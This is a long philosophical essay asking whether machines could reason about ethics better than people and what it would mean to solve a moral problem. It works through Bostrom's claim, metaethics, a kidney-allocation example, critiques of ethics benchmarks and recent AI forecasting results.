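# Can machines reason better than humans about ethics, and what would count as solving a moral problem?

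## The claim that a machine could do ethics better than people

Whether a machine could reason about ethics better than people depends partly on what a computer program can do with a description of a moral choice, and partly on whether moral problems have solutions. If they do, a sufficiently capable reasoner might find more solutions than people have, but if they don't, it is unclear what the extra capability would be for. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, briefly stated the optimistic view in 2003, long before any program could hold a passable conversation about a moral problem.

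### Bostrom's conditional

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Deep Blue, the chess computer, does not qualify because it was smart only at chess. Nor does the scientific community, which Bostrom thinks is too loosely integrated to count as one intellect. The mathematician I. J. Good had imagined something similar in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*). Good's definition raises the question of whether moral judgement is one of those activities.

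Bostrom claims that a superintelligence could do ethics better than human thinkers "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". He means that it could answer ethical questions more accurately insofar as they have correct answers that people can reach by reasoning and weighing evidence.

The claim is conditional, and it is hard to dispute because it largely follows from the definition of superintelligence. Bostrom includes "general wisdom" among the fields in which a superintelligence excels. Anyone who accepts that such an intellect could exist, and that some ethical questions can be answered by reasoning, has more or less accepted that a machine could do ethics better than people.

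Bostrom ranks the machine above people on ethical questions that have correct answers reachable by reasoning and evidence. He does not estimate what share of ethical questions are of this kind, or argue that any are. If none are, his conditional claim is still true but applies to nothing. Even if many are, the machine might not improve much on people, because people already answer some of them correctly. Nobody, however intelligent, can improve on the answer that it is wrong to torture children for amusement. The size of the machine's advantage therefore depends on how many of these questions people get wrong or cannot settle.

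Bostrom's passage contains two more claims, which assume less about ethics. One extends the conditional to policy and long-term planning: a superintelligence would be better than people at working out which policies lead to which results, and which means best serve "given aims". Somebody else supplies the aims, so this could be true even if no moral question had an answer. A machine that predicts transplant outcomes well could help a transplant authority that has decided to gain as many years of life as possible from its kidneys, but it could also help an authority with a much worse aim.

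The other claim is a proposal to delegate evaluation to the machine. People who are unsure how to evaluate possible outcomes could ask it to estimate how they would have evaluated them after very long and careful deliberation, with more memory and better intelligence. The machine could also help establish what people intend by a request, so that clumsy wording does less damage. It would be estimating a fact about human beings, though an odd one, since the deliberation never takes place. Such a fact could exist whether or not there are moral truths.

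There may be no single fact, however, about what people would conclude after ideal reflection. Bostrom ends his list of improvements with "and so forth", and the answer could depend on which improvements are chosen. A doctor with perfect recall of every patient she has treated might judge differently from the same doctor with a perfect grasp of statistics. Two doctors might still disagree after any amount of ideal reflection. Nobody could carry out the deliberation to check the machine's estimate.

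In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) expects something similar for a different reason. As AI systems come to match or exceed people in various areas, Lu sees no obvious reason, except an ad hoc one, to think ethical capacities will be the exception. This argument generalizes from other areas to ethics, so it is only as strong as the resemblance between them, which critics dispute. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that ethics is not puzzle-solving, because a moral problem is not a task whose answer anyone clever enough could work out and hand to the person who has to act. If he is right, a machine could outperform people at all the reasoning that goes into ethics and still not be better at ethics.

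### Four things "better" could mean

Suppose a hospital committee has to decide which of two patients gets a donated kidney, and it consults a machine. There are at least four ways in which the machine might do better than the committee:

- It might give more accurate verdicts, naming the patient who really ought to get the kidney more often than the committee would have done.
- It might reason better, by picking out the considerations that bear on the choice and drawing only the conclusions they support.
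- It might give better advice, so that the committee decides better after hearing it than it would have decided alone.
- If the hospital lets it run the allocation, it might behave better: it does what ought to be done, including when nobody is checking.

Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs by any process, while moral competence is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. A program that always picked the younger patient would have some moral performance but no moral competence. It would give the right verdict whenever the younger patient happened to have the stronger claim, but it would do so without any moral reasoning.

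Lu draws a strict line in roughly the same place, holding that a system that produces moral judgements, however satisfying, is not reasoning morally unless it can also derive the principles it should abide by. Lu concludes that current language models (programs that generate text by predicting the next fragment) do not reason morally. But Lu bases this conclusion on a description of how the models produce text, not on a test of what principles they can derive, so it is weaker evidence about the models than it may seem.

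Good advice depends on the person who receives it as well as on the adviser. A committee that gets a correct verdict without reasons it can understand may not know how to use it. A less accurate adviser who asks whether anyone has checked how many years each patient stands to gain might improve the decision more. Acting ethically is different from giving good advice, since a person can know exactly what she is obligated to do and still not do it.

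Bostrom mostly has accuracy in mind, though in his abstract he refers to the quality of the machine's moral thinking, which sounds more like reasoning, and the delegation proposal is about advice. He does not infer good conduct from any of this, since he thinks the designers would choose the machine's original motivations.

A fifth standard is agreement with people, which researchers often measure. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked several language models to choose between two kidney patients and compared their answers with those of human participants. They measured how often a model sided with the human majority, how its choice frequencies differed from the human ones, and how often it declined to choose. They used human answers as the standard because such cases often have "no single objective correct answer". That may be true, but they assume it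 without arguing for it. Either way, agreement scores cannot show that a machine does better than people. A model that matched the human answers perfectly would be exactly as good at ethics as the participants, and one that gave better answers would score lower, as if it had made mistakes.

### What moral judgements are

How much of ethics belongs to C depends in part on metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether anything makes them true. Four positions matter for Bostrom's conditional.

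Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. Some philosophers use the term more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) requires only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true, and treats independence from human thought as an additional requirement of some accounts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that any normative truths there are depend on what rational agents would agree to under some specified conditions of choice. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls her version "procedural realism", the view that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for arriving at them.

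In *Expressivism*, van Roojen (2015) describes expressivism as the view that moral sentences are conventional devices for expressing attitudes for or against something, rather than beliefs. On this view, calling an allocation unfair is closer to opposing it than to describing it.

Error theory holds that people who make moral judgements are trying to state truths but never succeed, because the world does not contain what would make those judgements true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares the error theorist to an atheist, who takes "God exists" to be a genuine assertion but thinks nothing in the world makes it true.

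Bostrom's "cognitive pursuit" is different from the metaethical thesis called cognitivism, though the two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes cognitivism as the thesis that moral statements express beliefs and can be true or false. This thesis concerns what people do when they make a moral judgement. It does not imply that any such judgement is true, or that anyone could find out which ones are.

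The error theorist shows the gap most clearly. She is a cognitivist, but she thinks it is untrue that the first patient ought to get the kidney and also untrue that the second ought to. If she is right, more intelligence would not help, because there is no correct answer to reach. Realism does not close the gap either, because a realist can hold that there are moral facts but that nobody is ever justified in a belief about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its discussion of anti-realism, notes some tension between wanting moral facts to be objective and wanting a guarantee that people can know them, since everyone could be mistaken about facts that do not depend on anyone's mental activity.

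Someone can reject cognitivism and still think that reasoning has a large role in ethics. The philosopher R. M. Hare took moral judgements to be universal prescriptions, so whoever calls an action wrong is committed to calling every relevantly similar action wrong, whoever does it and whenever. A person who breaks that rule has made a mistake that others can point out by argument. Later expressivists have tried to justify more of ordinary moral argument without treating moral judgements as true in any robust sense. Lu relies on work of this kind to argue that asking a machine for moral reasoning does not commit anyone to cognitivism.

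That seems right, but consistency still allows many different sets of attitudes. Two people with fully consistent attitudes may still want the kidney to go to different patients. So an expressivist can agree that a machine might reason better than people about ethics, but she will be slower to agree that its verdicts would be more accurate, unless "accurate" is meant in a fairly minimal sense.

Bostrom's other two claims depend much less on this dispute. Which policies lead to which results is an ordinary factual question on all four views. How people would judge after long reflection is also a factual question, insofar as it has a determinate answer, but its importance varies between the views. If moral truth just is what suitably idealised judges would endorse, as some constructivists think, a good estimate of their judgement comes close to being the moral answer. A realist would treat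 that estimate as evidence at best, since even ideal judges might be wrong.

### The kidney case

Choosing who gets a donor kidney helps show where a machine might do better than people and where it might not. A hospital has one kidney and two eligible patients who need it, and the kidney would suit either of them.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 35 | 60 |
| Dependants | Two | None |
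| Drinking | Heavy | None |
| Time on the waiting list | Shorter | Longer |
| Expected gain from the transplant | 20 life-years | 12 life-years |

Researchers have used pairs like this for years. *Indecision Modeling* (2020), a study of how people respond when they cannot decide, described each patient by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependants. It used organ allocation because algorithms already influence who gets which organ, there are far fewer organs than people who need them, and deciding who should receive one raises serious ethical dilemmas. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) built eight patient profiles from three attributes with two values each and asked each participant to judge all 28 possible pairs. It also specified that the drinking took place before diagnosis, because drinking afterwards disqualifies a patient from the waiting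 list. Patient A's drinking also took place before diagnosis, so the rules don't settle the case.

The example is artificial. Dickerson and colleagues note that real allocation policies face medical, logistical and regulatory constraints that such dilemmas leave out. The simple version still preserves the conflict. Patient A is younger, supports two people and would gain eight more years of life. Patient B has waited longer, and anyone who holds Patient A's drinking against him has a second reason to prefer B.

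People split over choices of this kind. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney and asked them to explain their reasoning aloud. Everyone saw the same two difficult pairs of patients, along with one pair tailored to their own stated views. On one of the shared pairs 14 of the 20 chose the first patient, and on the other 12 did. The interviews show in some detail how people get from a description of two patients to a decision. But twenty interviews are too few to establish how common any pattern of reasoning is, and the way people decide may not be the way they ought to.

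Moral reasoning, in the sense that matters for Bostrom's claim, means using supporting considerations to get from a description of a situation to a judgement about what ought to be done. In the kidney case, this involves at least the first five of the seven steps below. The last two begin after a judgement has been reached.

1. Establish the facts. Somebody has to ask whether 20 and 12 life-years are sound estimates, how long Patient B can safely go on waiting, and whether Patient A is likely to start drinking again.
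2. Notice which facts matter. Almost all of the people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed ruled out race, gender and religion unprompted, but they disagreed about dependants. Drinking divided them too, and in a more complicated way. Some treated it as a clue to how well the patient would look after the new kidney, others as something for which the patient should answer.
3. Check for consistency. If the committee passed over a heavy drinker last month, it has to pass over Patient A for the same reason or find a relevant difference between the two.
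4. Weigh what is left. Some interviewees dropped small differences and then went by the single feature they cared about most, while others awarded each patient points. Many thought of themselves as giving weights to the features, yet when the interviewers asked, they could say only which weighed more and not by how much.
5. Test the result and revise. A verdict for Patient A may clash with a principle the committee also holds, for instance that a place in the queue counts for something, and then either the verdict or the principle has to change. Four of the 20 interviewees changed an opinion in the course of the conversation. One had said that working hours should not matter, then found himself or herself using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. The steps do not always come in order.
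6. Explain the verdict, above all to the patient who does not get the kidney.
7. Act on it. Somebody has to send the kidney to one patient and leave the other on the list, and a person who has judged correctly can still fail to do that.

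## What it would mean for a moral question to be solved

A committee can decide who gets a kidney, by vote or by coin toss, without solving the moral question of who ought to get it. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes moral solutions to a disagreement, which apply a moral theory and largely disregard who holds which view, from compromise solutions, which seek a settlement between the parties. A machine that perfectly predicted the committee's vote would not answer the moral question, unless winning a vote is what makes an allocation right.

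A moral question is solved only if the answer is correct by some standard. At least four candidate standards exist, and they differ in who can accept them and in how well a person could check that a machine had met them.

### Four standards of correctness

The most ambitious standard is that the answer matches a moral fact. "Patient A ought to get the kidney" meets it if A ought to get the kidney regardless of what anyone thinks. Moral realists accept this standard, error theorists think that no answer meets it, and expressivists can accept it only in a minimal sense.

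Nobody can observe a moral fact the way a surgeon can observe whether a kidney is working, so the evidence that a moral question had been solved would have to be indirect. The answer might fit the moral judgements people are surest of, or people who began with opposite views might come to accept it for good reasons. Both kinds of evidence depend on human moral judgement, which may be unreliable. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, discusses a challenge from the philosophers Sharon Street and Richard Joyce, who argue that if moral realism is true, our moral beliefs are systematically unjustified. Roughly, evolution favoured the moral inclinations that helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, and it would have favoured them whatever the moral facts were, so it would be a coincidence if the inclinations matched the facts. Realists can reply that people also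 evolved a general capacity to reason and can use it to correct their inclinations. The challenge is still a problem for anyone who hopes to check a machine against the moral facts, because a machine that learned from human writing may have picked up the same inclinations, and the people checking it would share them.

Another standard is what a fully informed and impartial judge would endorse. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that moral statements are about the reactions of an ideal observer. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine them all, has no stake in the outcome and no special attachment to anyone involved, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. As with Bostrom's delegation proposal, some constructivists can treat the observer's judgement as the moral answer, while realists can treat it only as evidence. An error theorist can agree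 that the observer would favour A and still deny that this obliges the committee to do anything.

Evidence about the ideal observer would come from real people who move a little closer to the ideal. Suppose the committee members judge the case once, again after reading both patients' full medical histories, and again after talking to people who have lived on dialysis. If most of them move towards B each time, that is some evidence that an ideal observer would choose B. People can check whether a machine's claim agrees with shifts like these, but they can't check the rest of the extrapolation to a fully ideal observer. Two observers who fit Firth's description might also still differ in temperament.

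T. M. Scanlon's standard is about justifying principles to other people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) he holds, roughly, that an action is wrong if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each person objects on his or her own behalf, and the objections then have to be compared. Patient B can object to a principle that gives a kidney to whoever would gain the most years, because he would lose 12 years of life after a long wait. Patient A can object to a principle that gives it to whoever has waited longest, because he would lose 20. A would have the stronger objection if only the size of the loss mattered. But B can add that a rule about years gained would keep sending older patients to the back of the queue, and this counts too, because Scanlon is assessing principles for general use.

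Constructivists are the most natural supporters of this standard. A realist could also accept it as an account of what moral wrongness consists in. An expressivist can use it but will take "reasonably" to express an attitude, and an error theorist may doubt that the kind of reasons it needs exist. We have evidence that an answer meets the standard when people have looked hard for a reasonable objection, above all on behalf of whoever does worst, and have not found one. Human checkers may be unable to prove that no good objection exists, but they can often understand one when they hear it, and a single good objection defeats the answer. Deciding whether an objection is reasonable takes moral judgement, so they can't make the check mechanical.

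The least demanding standard is that the answer corrects a mistake in how a person applies her own commitments. Suppose a committee member believes that past drinking should make no difference, but has ranked the drinker lower in every case this year. A machine could point this out, and she might agree that she has been making a mistake. People with any of the four metaethical views can accept this as an improvement, since even an error theorist can agree that the member was violating her own standard. The evidence is that she still recognises the error a month later, when nobody is pressing her. She can check the claim herself, although she may misremember her commitments or let a fluent machine talk her into new ones.

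This standard doesn't guarantee much. She could remove the conflict by ignoring drinking from now on or by deciding that drinking matters after all. Choosing between these is part of the method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. A person whose commitments are cruel but consistent has no such conflict to remove.

So the weakest standard is the easiest for people to check a machine's answer against. An answer that removes one member's inconsistency may help her, but that doesn't make it the right answer for the patients. An answer that matches a moral fact would be right for everyone, but people would have trouble recognizing it.

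### The checking problem

Chess and formal mathematics don't have this difficulty, because checking a result is much easier than finding it. The rules of chess define a win, so a beginner who understands none of an engine's moves can watch it play a hundred games and count its wins, even if it is far better than any human player. Mathematicians have the proof checker, a program that accepts a line of a formal proof only if it is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. Someone who trusts the checker doesn't need to trust the proof's author or see how anyone could have thought of the proof.

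Ethics has no agreed scorer of this kind. A panel of moral experts could fill the role, but somebody would have to choose its members. The philosopher Cholbi argues that the two main conditions for being a moral expert, one about the expert's knowledge and the other about their testimony, both depend on moral theory. If that is right, a utilitarian (who thinks the right action is the one that does the most good) and a Kantian (who thinks there are duties that no amount of good can override) may appoint different judges, and whether a machine passes could depend on who chose the panel.

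Taking an expert's word on a moral question also seems odd, though people do it all the time on medical questions. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath raises this as a puzzle for realists: if ethics is relevantly like medicine, why does moral deference seem suspicious? *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes that deferring on a moral question is like deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to know than oneself. If so, the suspicion should fade if people had reason to think that a machine was better placed. A good track record would give them that reason in medicine, but in ethics they would first need a way to tell which of the machine's answers were right.

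Lu draws a more hopeful comparison with board games. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers attributed its success to massive search and evaluation rules written by people. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, found new strategies that professionals began to study and copy. Lu thinks that if a machine developed moral principles nobody had supplied, and people learned from them, it might be reasonable to credit the machine with a morality of its own. That could be so, but the professionals had good reason to copy AlphaGo's strange moves because AlphaGo was winning. People have also learned and spread bad moral ideas, so adopting a machine's principles would not show that they are correct.

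History might offer a partial way to score a model's moral reasoning. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before the movement to abolish slavery, then see whether it condemned slavery. If it did, that would be impressive evidence that it could go beyond the moral opinion it was trained on. But the researchers would be scoring it against a conclusion people have since reached. For a question people haven't answered yet, they would have to assume that the ability carries over.

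A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from certain axioms, but not that the axioms are true or that the formal statement captures what the mathematician wanted to know. People could check some moral arguments in the same limited way. They could confirm that a verdict for A follows from the two medical estimates and the premise that the hospital should maximise life-years, but most of the moral disagreement is about that premise.

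### What expert disagreement shows

Philosophers who specialise in these questions have not agreed on a theory. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world 100 philosophical questions. One was about the three main families of theory in normative ethics, the study of what people ought to do. Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes, deontologists give a central place to duties and prohibitions, and virtue ethicists start from good character. The other questions in the table are about particular cases or practices. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give the share of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer. The shares can add up to more than 100% because people could endorse more than one answer.

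| Question | Answers | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Which theory of normative ethics? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% | 34% |
| Divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one? | Switch 63%, don't switch 13% | 25% |
| Push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley and save five? | Don't push 56%, push 22% | 23% |
| Is first-trimester abortion permissible, with no special circumstances? | Permissible 82%, impermissible 13% | 6% |
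| Is capital punishment permissible? | Impermissible 75%, permissible 18% | 7% |

No theory has a majority. Virtue ethics, the most popular, was the only choice of 25% of respondents, compared with 21% for consequentialism and 20% for deontology. A machine that reasoned flawlessly from any one of these theories would start from a premise that most of the philosophers surveyed don't endorse.

Academic philosophers agree much more about some cases than about the theories. Nearly five times as many would divert the trolley as would not, although theorists of all three kinds took part. The majority on abortion was slightly larger than the 80% who accepted that there is an external world we can know about. This agreement isn't proof, since they may share a political outlook as well as training. The kidney case is harder than most practical moral questions because the researchers who use pairs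 like this want the considerations to be closely matched.

Such disagreement doesn't show that there is no answer, though some people think it does. In the same survey, 67% leaned towards atheism and 19% towards theism, yet hardly anyone concludes that there is no fact about whether God exists. The inference also undermines itself, because the respondents disagreed about moral realism too, with 62% for it and 26% against. If disagreement showed that a question had no answer, there would be no answer to whether moral realism is true.

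Disagreement doesn't by itself show that moral questions are hard, either. People can disagree about an easy question because one of them hasn't heard a relevant fact, they mean different things by a word, or one of them would rather not accept the answer. About 48% of the philosophers thought it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances. Someone who enjoys meat has a motive for thinking so, which could keep a disagreement going even if the arguments were one-sided.

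It would be more informative to see whether people still disagree once they share the facts, use their words in the same way and have nothing to gain. If they converge, the question probably had an answer, at least by the ideal-observer standard, and their disagreement came from something they could correct. If they still disagree, that is some evidence that ideal observers would too, although a realist can still say that one side is mistaken. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these possibilities, but a machine might help to, for instance by finding that two committee members differ only because one thinks Patient A is more likely to drink again.

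Disagreement can matter in another way even if every moral question has an answer. Some philosophers hold that a person doesn't know she is right if someone equally well placed to judge disagrees with her and she has no independent reason to think the other person is mistaken. If this controversial view is correct, a committee might receive the right answer from a machine and still not know that it is right.

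### Whether ethics benchmarks assume moral realism

Researchers usually measure progress in AI with benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers, and the scoring needs a ground truth, a set of answers that count as correct. In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. They say that researchers who think they can are tacitly assuming that there are moral facts and that people have access to them. The first assumption is moral realism and the second is a claim about knowledge, and researchers can't take either for granted.

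LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game in which people chose between outcomes when a driverless car could not avoid an accident. A company could train its cars to agree with the players' answers, get a high score and advertise its cars as more ethical than its competitor's. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that the score measures agreement with the players, and would measure ethics only if the players' average opinion were a good proxy for the moral facts, assuming there are any. They add that such dilemmas are poor test items because philosophers design them to bring out tensions between theories and intuitions, not to have a right answer.

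LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that a benchmark may not need real moral facts, since a vision system can learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses even though unicorns don't exist. They answer that the pictures are real and that people agree about what counts as a unicorn. If there are no moral facts, researchers can at best collect accurate data about preferences or conventions, and a model's score will measure how well it matches those.

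This is a fair criticism of anyone who calls agreement with survey answers "ethics". The best reply is that a benchmark needs correct answers, but they needn't be independent of what anyone thinks. A constructivist, like 21% of the philosophers who answered PhilPapers' more detailed question about the nature of morality, could regard a benchmark as an attempt to estimate what the correct procedure would yield. LaCroix and Luccioni nearly allow this when they say each metaethical theory brings its own standard for benchmarking. They deny that these other standards would measure anything objective, but a constructivist may think her standard is objective enough.

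Researchers can also score reasoning relative to a theory. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate two tasks that benchmarks tend to conflate. In one, a model predicts how a population's judgements on a question are distributed. In the other, it takes a question and a moral theory, and produces a judgement with a justification that validly derives it from the theory's principles and the morally relevant features of the case. A model can succeed at either task and fail at the other. Given a theory on which the hospital should maximise life-years, the derivation in the kidney case depends on 20 life-years being more than 12. A model that chose A because he is younger would reach the same verdict but fail the second task. An error theorist could score the answers, since she only has to know what the theory implies.

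Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no shared dataset of what the various theories imply, so each team builds its own, and a model may do well on one version of consequentialism and badly on another. Even with a perfect dataset, a high score would show that a model can apply the theories, but not which theory to apply.

LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that a benchmark would be impossible even if realism were true, because a machine can face endlessly many situations and no dataset can include all the rare ones. They note that a chess program that meets an unfamiliar position may lose a game, but a machine that acts in the world may do serious harm. That is a good reason not to rely on an average score. But the argument for impossibility seems too strong, because it would also count against medical examinations, which can't include every patient a doctor will meet. An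 examination tests a sample of cases, and the result is fallible evidence of how the candidate would handle others.

Benchmarks face a more awkward problem if they are meant to show that a machine is better than people. LaCroix and Luccioni observe that different normative theories often prescribe the same action. Researchers could use such cases to identify machines that get them badly wrong, but a machine would have little room to do better than careful people. A machine might do better on questions like the kidney case, but researchers have no agreed answers to score it against.

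### Too many moral facts

The difficulty might remain even if realism were true and a machine had complete access to the moral facts. The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta argues that there may be too many ethical facts, with nothing to determine which of them to follow.

Two imaginary communities illustrate the worry. The first uses the word "ought" for a property that depends mostly on how much good an action does. The second has a word, "ought-2", that plays the same role in its members' lives (they feel guilty when they don't act accordingly, and blame others who don't), but refers to a property that depends mostly on honouring prior claims. Suppose that Patient A ought to get the kidney and that Patient B ought-2 to get it. Both could be objective facts. A machine could report each of them accurately, and the committee would still have to decide which to act on, however many more facts of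 either kind it learned. If the committee asks which it ought to follow, the answer is likely to favour "ought", just as asking which it ought-2 to follow is likely to favour "ought-2".

The realist's best reply is that only one of these properties has real authority over what people do. On this view, the second community is wrong about what matters, however firmly its members organise their lives around their word. But the realist then has to explain what that authority is. If it is just another property of the first community's "ought", the second community can point to a matching property of its own, and the same worry arises.

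A more modest reply is that the committee already uses one of the two words. It asked who ought to get the kidney, in its own sense of "ought", and wanted an accurate answer to that question. This seems right, and it may be enough in an ordinary hospital. But the reply relies on what the committee already cares about to pick out the relevant facts. A machine that served two communities with different concerns couldn't settle their dispute by listing the moral facts, even if the list were complete.

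### Tests for a claimed solution

People can still ask some useful questions about a proposed solution without already knowing the answer:

1. By what standard is it correct? Evidence that a verdict removes one person's inconsistency is not evidence that it matches a moral fact.
2. Are its factual premises true? If Patient A would gain 10 years and not 20, an argument from life-years no longer supports giving him the kidney.
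3. Does the verdict follow from the stated reasons, and does it change when they change? If the reason is life-years, exchanging the two patients' estimates should reverse the verdict, and exchanging their names should not.
4. What is the best objection that the losing patient could make, and does the solution answer it?
5. Which of its premises do informed people dispute? If the argument works only for someone who already thinks that life-years should decide, it has solved the problem only for people who think so.
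6. Do people who disagreed at first come to accept it once they understand the reasons, and do they still accept it when nobody is trying to persuade them?

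## The part of a moral question that facts can settle

A committee member who wants the kidney to add as many years of life as possible will give it to Patient A, because the doctors estimate that A would gain 20 years and Patient B would gain 12. Her argument has one moral premise, that the hospital should maximise life-years, and two factual premises, the doctors' estimates. If new evidence shows that A's drinking cuts his expected gain to 10 years, she should switch to Patient B, and she can do so without changing her values.

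The estimate of 20 years depends on further predictions. Suppose A would gain 22 years if he stayed sober and only 2 if he started drinking again. A 10% chance of relapse then gives an expected gain of 20 years, and a 60% chance gives 10. At 50% the expected gain is 12 years, the same as for the other patient, so the member should switch if she thinks a relapse is more likely than not. Two members who both want to maximise life-years could argue bitterly about A, and accuse each other of callousness, when they disagree only about the chance that he will drink.

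Other members may care about something else, and the new estimate won't move them:

| What the member thinks should decide | Verdict if A gains 20 years | Verdict if A gains 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained | A | B |
| Time on the waiting list | B | B |
| Number of dependants | A | A |
| Past drinking, treated as a fault | B | B |

Different facts could still change the members' minds. The hospital may have recorded B's waiting time wrongly, or A's dependants may be about to start earning. Evidence that A had little control over his drinking might sway someone who blames him for it. But no finding about either patient will persuade a member who thinks waiting matters in its own right to judge by life-years instead, because facts alone don't yield a conclusion about what ought to be done.

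A principle can also rest on a factual belief that its holder has never stated. Perhaps the member supports the queue only because she thinks doctors with more discretion would favour patients like themselves. Her colleagues can find out by asking whether she would still support it if the doctors were impartial. If she says no, a study of how doctors choose could change her mind about the principle as well as the verdict.

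### How much disagreement survives

Facts could settle part of many public disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of the death penalty, which people often disagree about because they disagree about its effects. The entry calls a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the best circumstances human inquirers could hope for, where they shared the relevant facts and were free of bias and faulty reasoning. How much existing disagreement is radical is largely an empirical question, but few studies have tried to answer it.

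In the 1950s the philosopher Richard Brandt found that the Hopi, a Native American people, differed from white Americans in basic moral attitudes. He thought that differences in non-moral belief could not explain this. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias later argued that radical moral disagreement exists, using research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett on why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. Cohen and Nisbett's explanation was a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses even to minor insults. They traced it to settlers from herding economies, where a reputation for violent retaliation helped deter cattle thieves.

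Violence rates alone wouldn't show a moral disagreement, because people often do what they think is wrong. Cohen and Nisbett also tested attitudes by sending employers letters from an invented job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight over his honour. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North. Doris and Plakias think it unreasonable to attribute this regional difference to ignorance of non-moral facts or to any other obvious distortion.

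They are rightly tentative about this. In *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, Fitzpatrick disputes the inference by appealing to hypotheses about how people acquire moral norms and make ordinary moral judgements. Someone who has absorbed a norm about insults from his neighbours may never have examined it. The experiments don't show what he would think after comparing it with his other beliefs, so a realist can still blame the disagreement on too little reflection.

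Experiments with vignettes control the facts more tightly, because everyone reads the same case. Abarbanell and Hauser reported in 2010 that people in a rural Mayan community did not treat the difference between causing a harm and allowing it as morally significant, though many other people do. The interviews by Keswani and colleagues are closer to the kidney case, and participants disagreed about both pairs that they all saw. Their disagreements may not have been purely moral, because people who read the same description could still guess differently about whether a drinker would look after his new kidney.

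Some moral disagreement therefore remains even when people agree on the facts. Philosophers, for example, disagree about trolley cases, in which the facts are stipulated. Nobody has a good estimate of how much disagreement would also remain after long reflection. To make one, researchers would first have to agree on what counts as reflecting well, which philosophers also dispute.

### How good machines are at the facts

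Forecasting is the part of Bostrom's claim about policy that researchers can test best, because they can wait and see who was right. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting public events. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the best system, from the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the one observed, so the result is consistent with equal accuracy but does not establish it.

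Cassi's system also does much of what a hospital committee would want from a research assistant. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning before the system produces a final probability. ForecastBench scores only that probability, though, so a good score doesn't show that a doctor could rely on the system's summary of the evidence.

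The forecasting platform Metaculus separately compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The last two gaps are too small to show that the professionals were better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the platform's open summer tournament, the Metaculus Cup, AI systems took first, second and fifth place, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

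The ForecastBench result in particular calls for caution. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them, which Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in the outcome, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and has planned a new human round. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest time horizons. On questions from prediction markets, forecasters are given the current market price, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no forecaster, human or machine, had reliably beaten it. Some of the apparent skill may come from staying close to that price.

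Machines that only roughly matched the best human forecasters would still help most committees a lot, because most committees have no superforecasters, and a team of them costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. People can also use machines to improve their own forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, made their forecasts 24–28% more accurate.

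The forecast that the kidney committee needs is harder than most forecasts on the leaderboards. A patient's gain from a transplant is the difference between how long he would live with the kidney and how long he would live without it, and the hospital can observe only one of these. Past records can mislead because, if surgeons have tended to give kidneys to healthier patients, those patients would have lived longer than the others even without a transplant. A system that compares patients who received kidneys with those who didn't will then exaggerate the benefit of a transplant.

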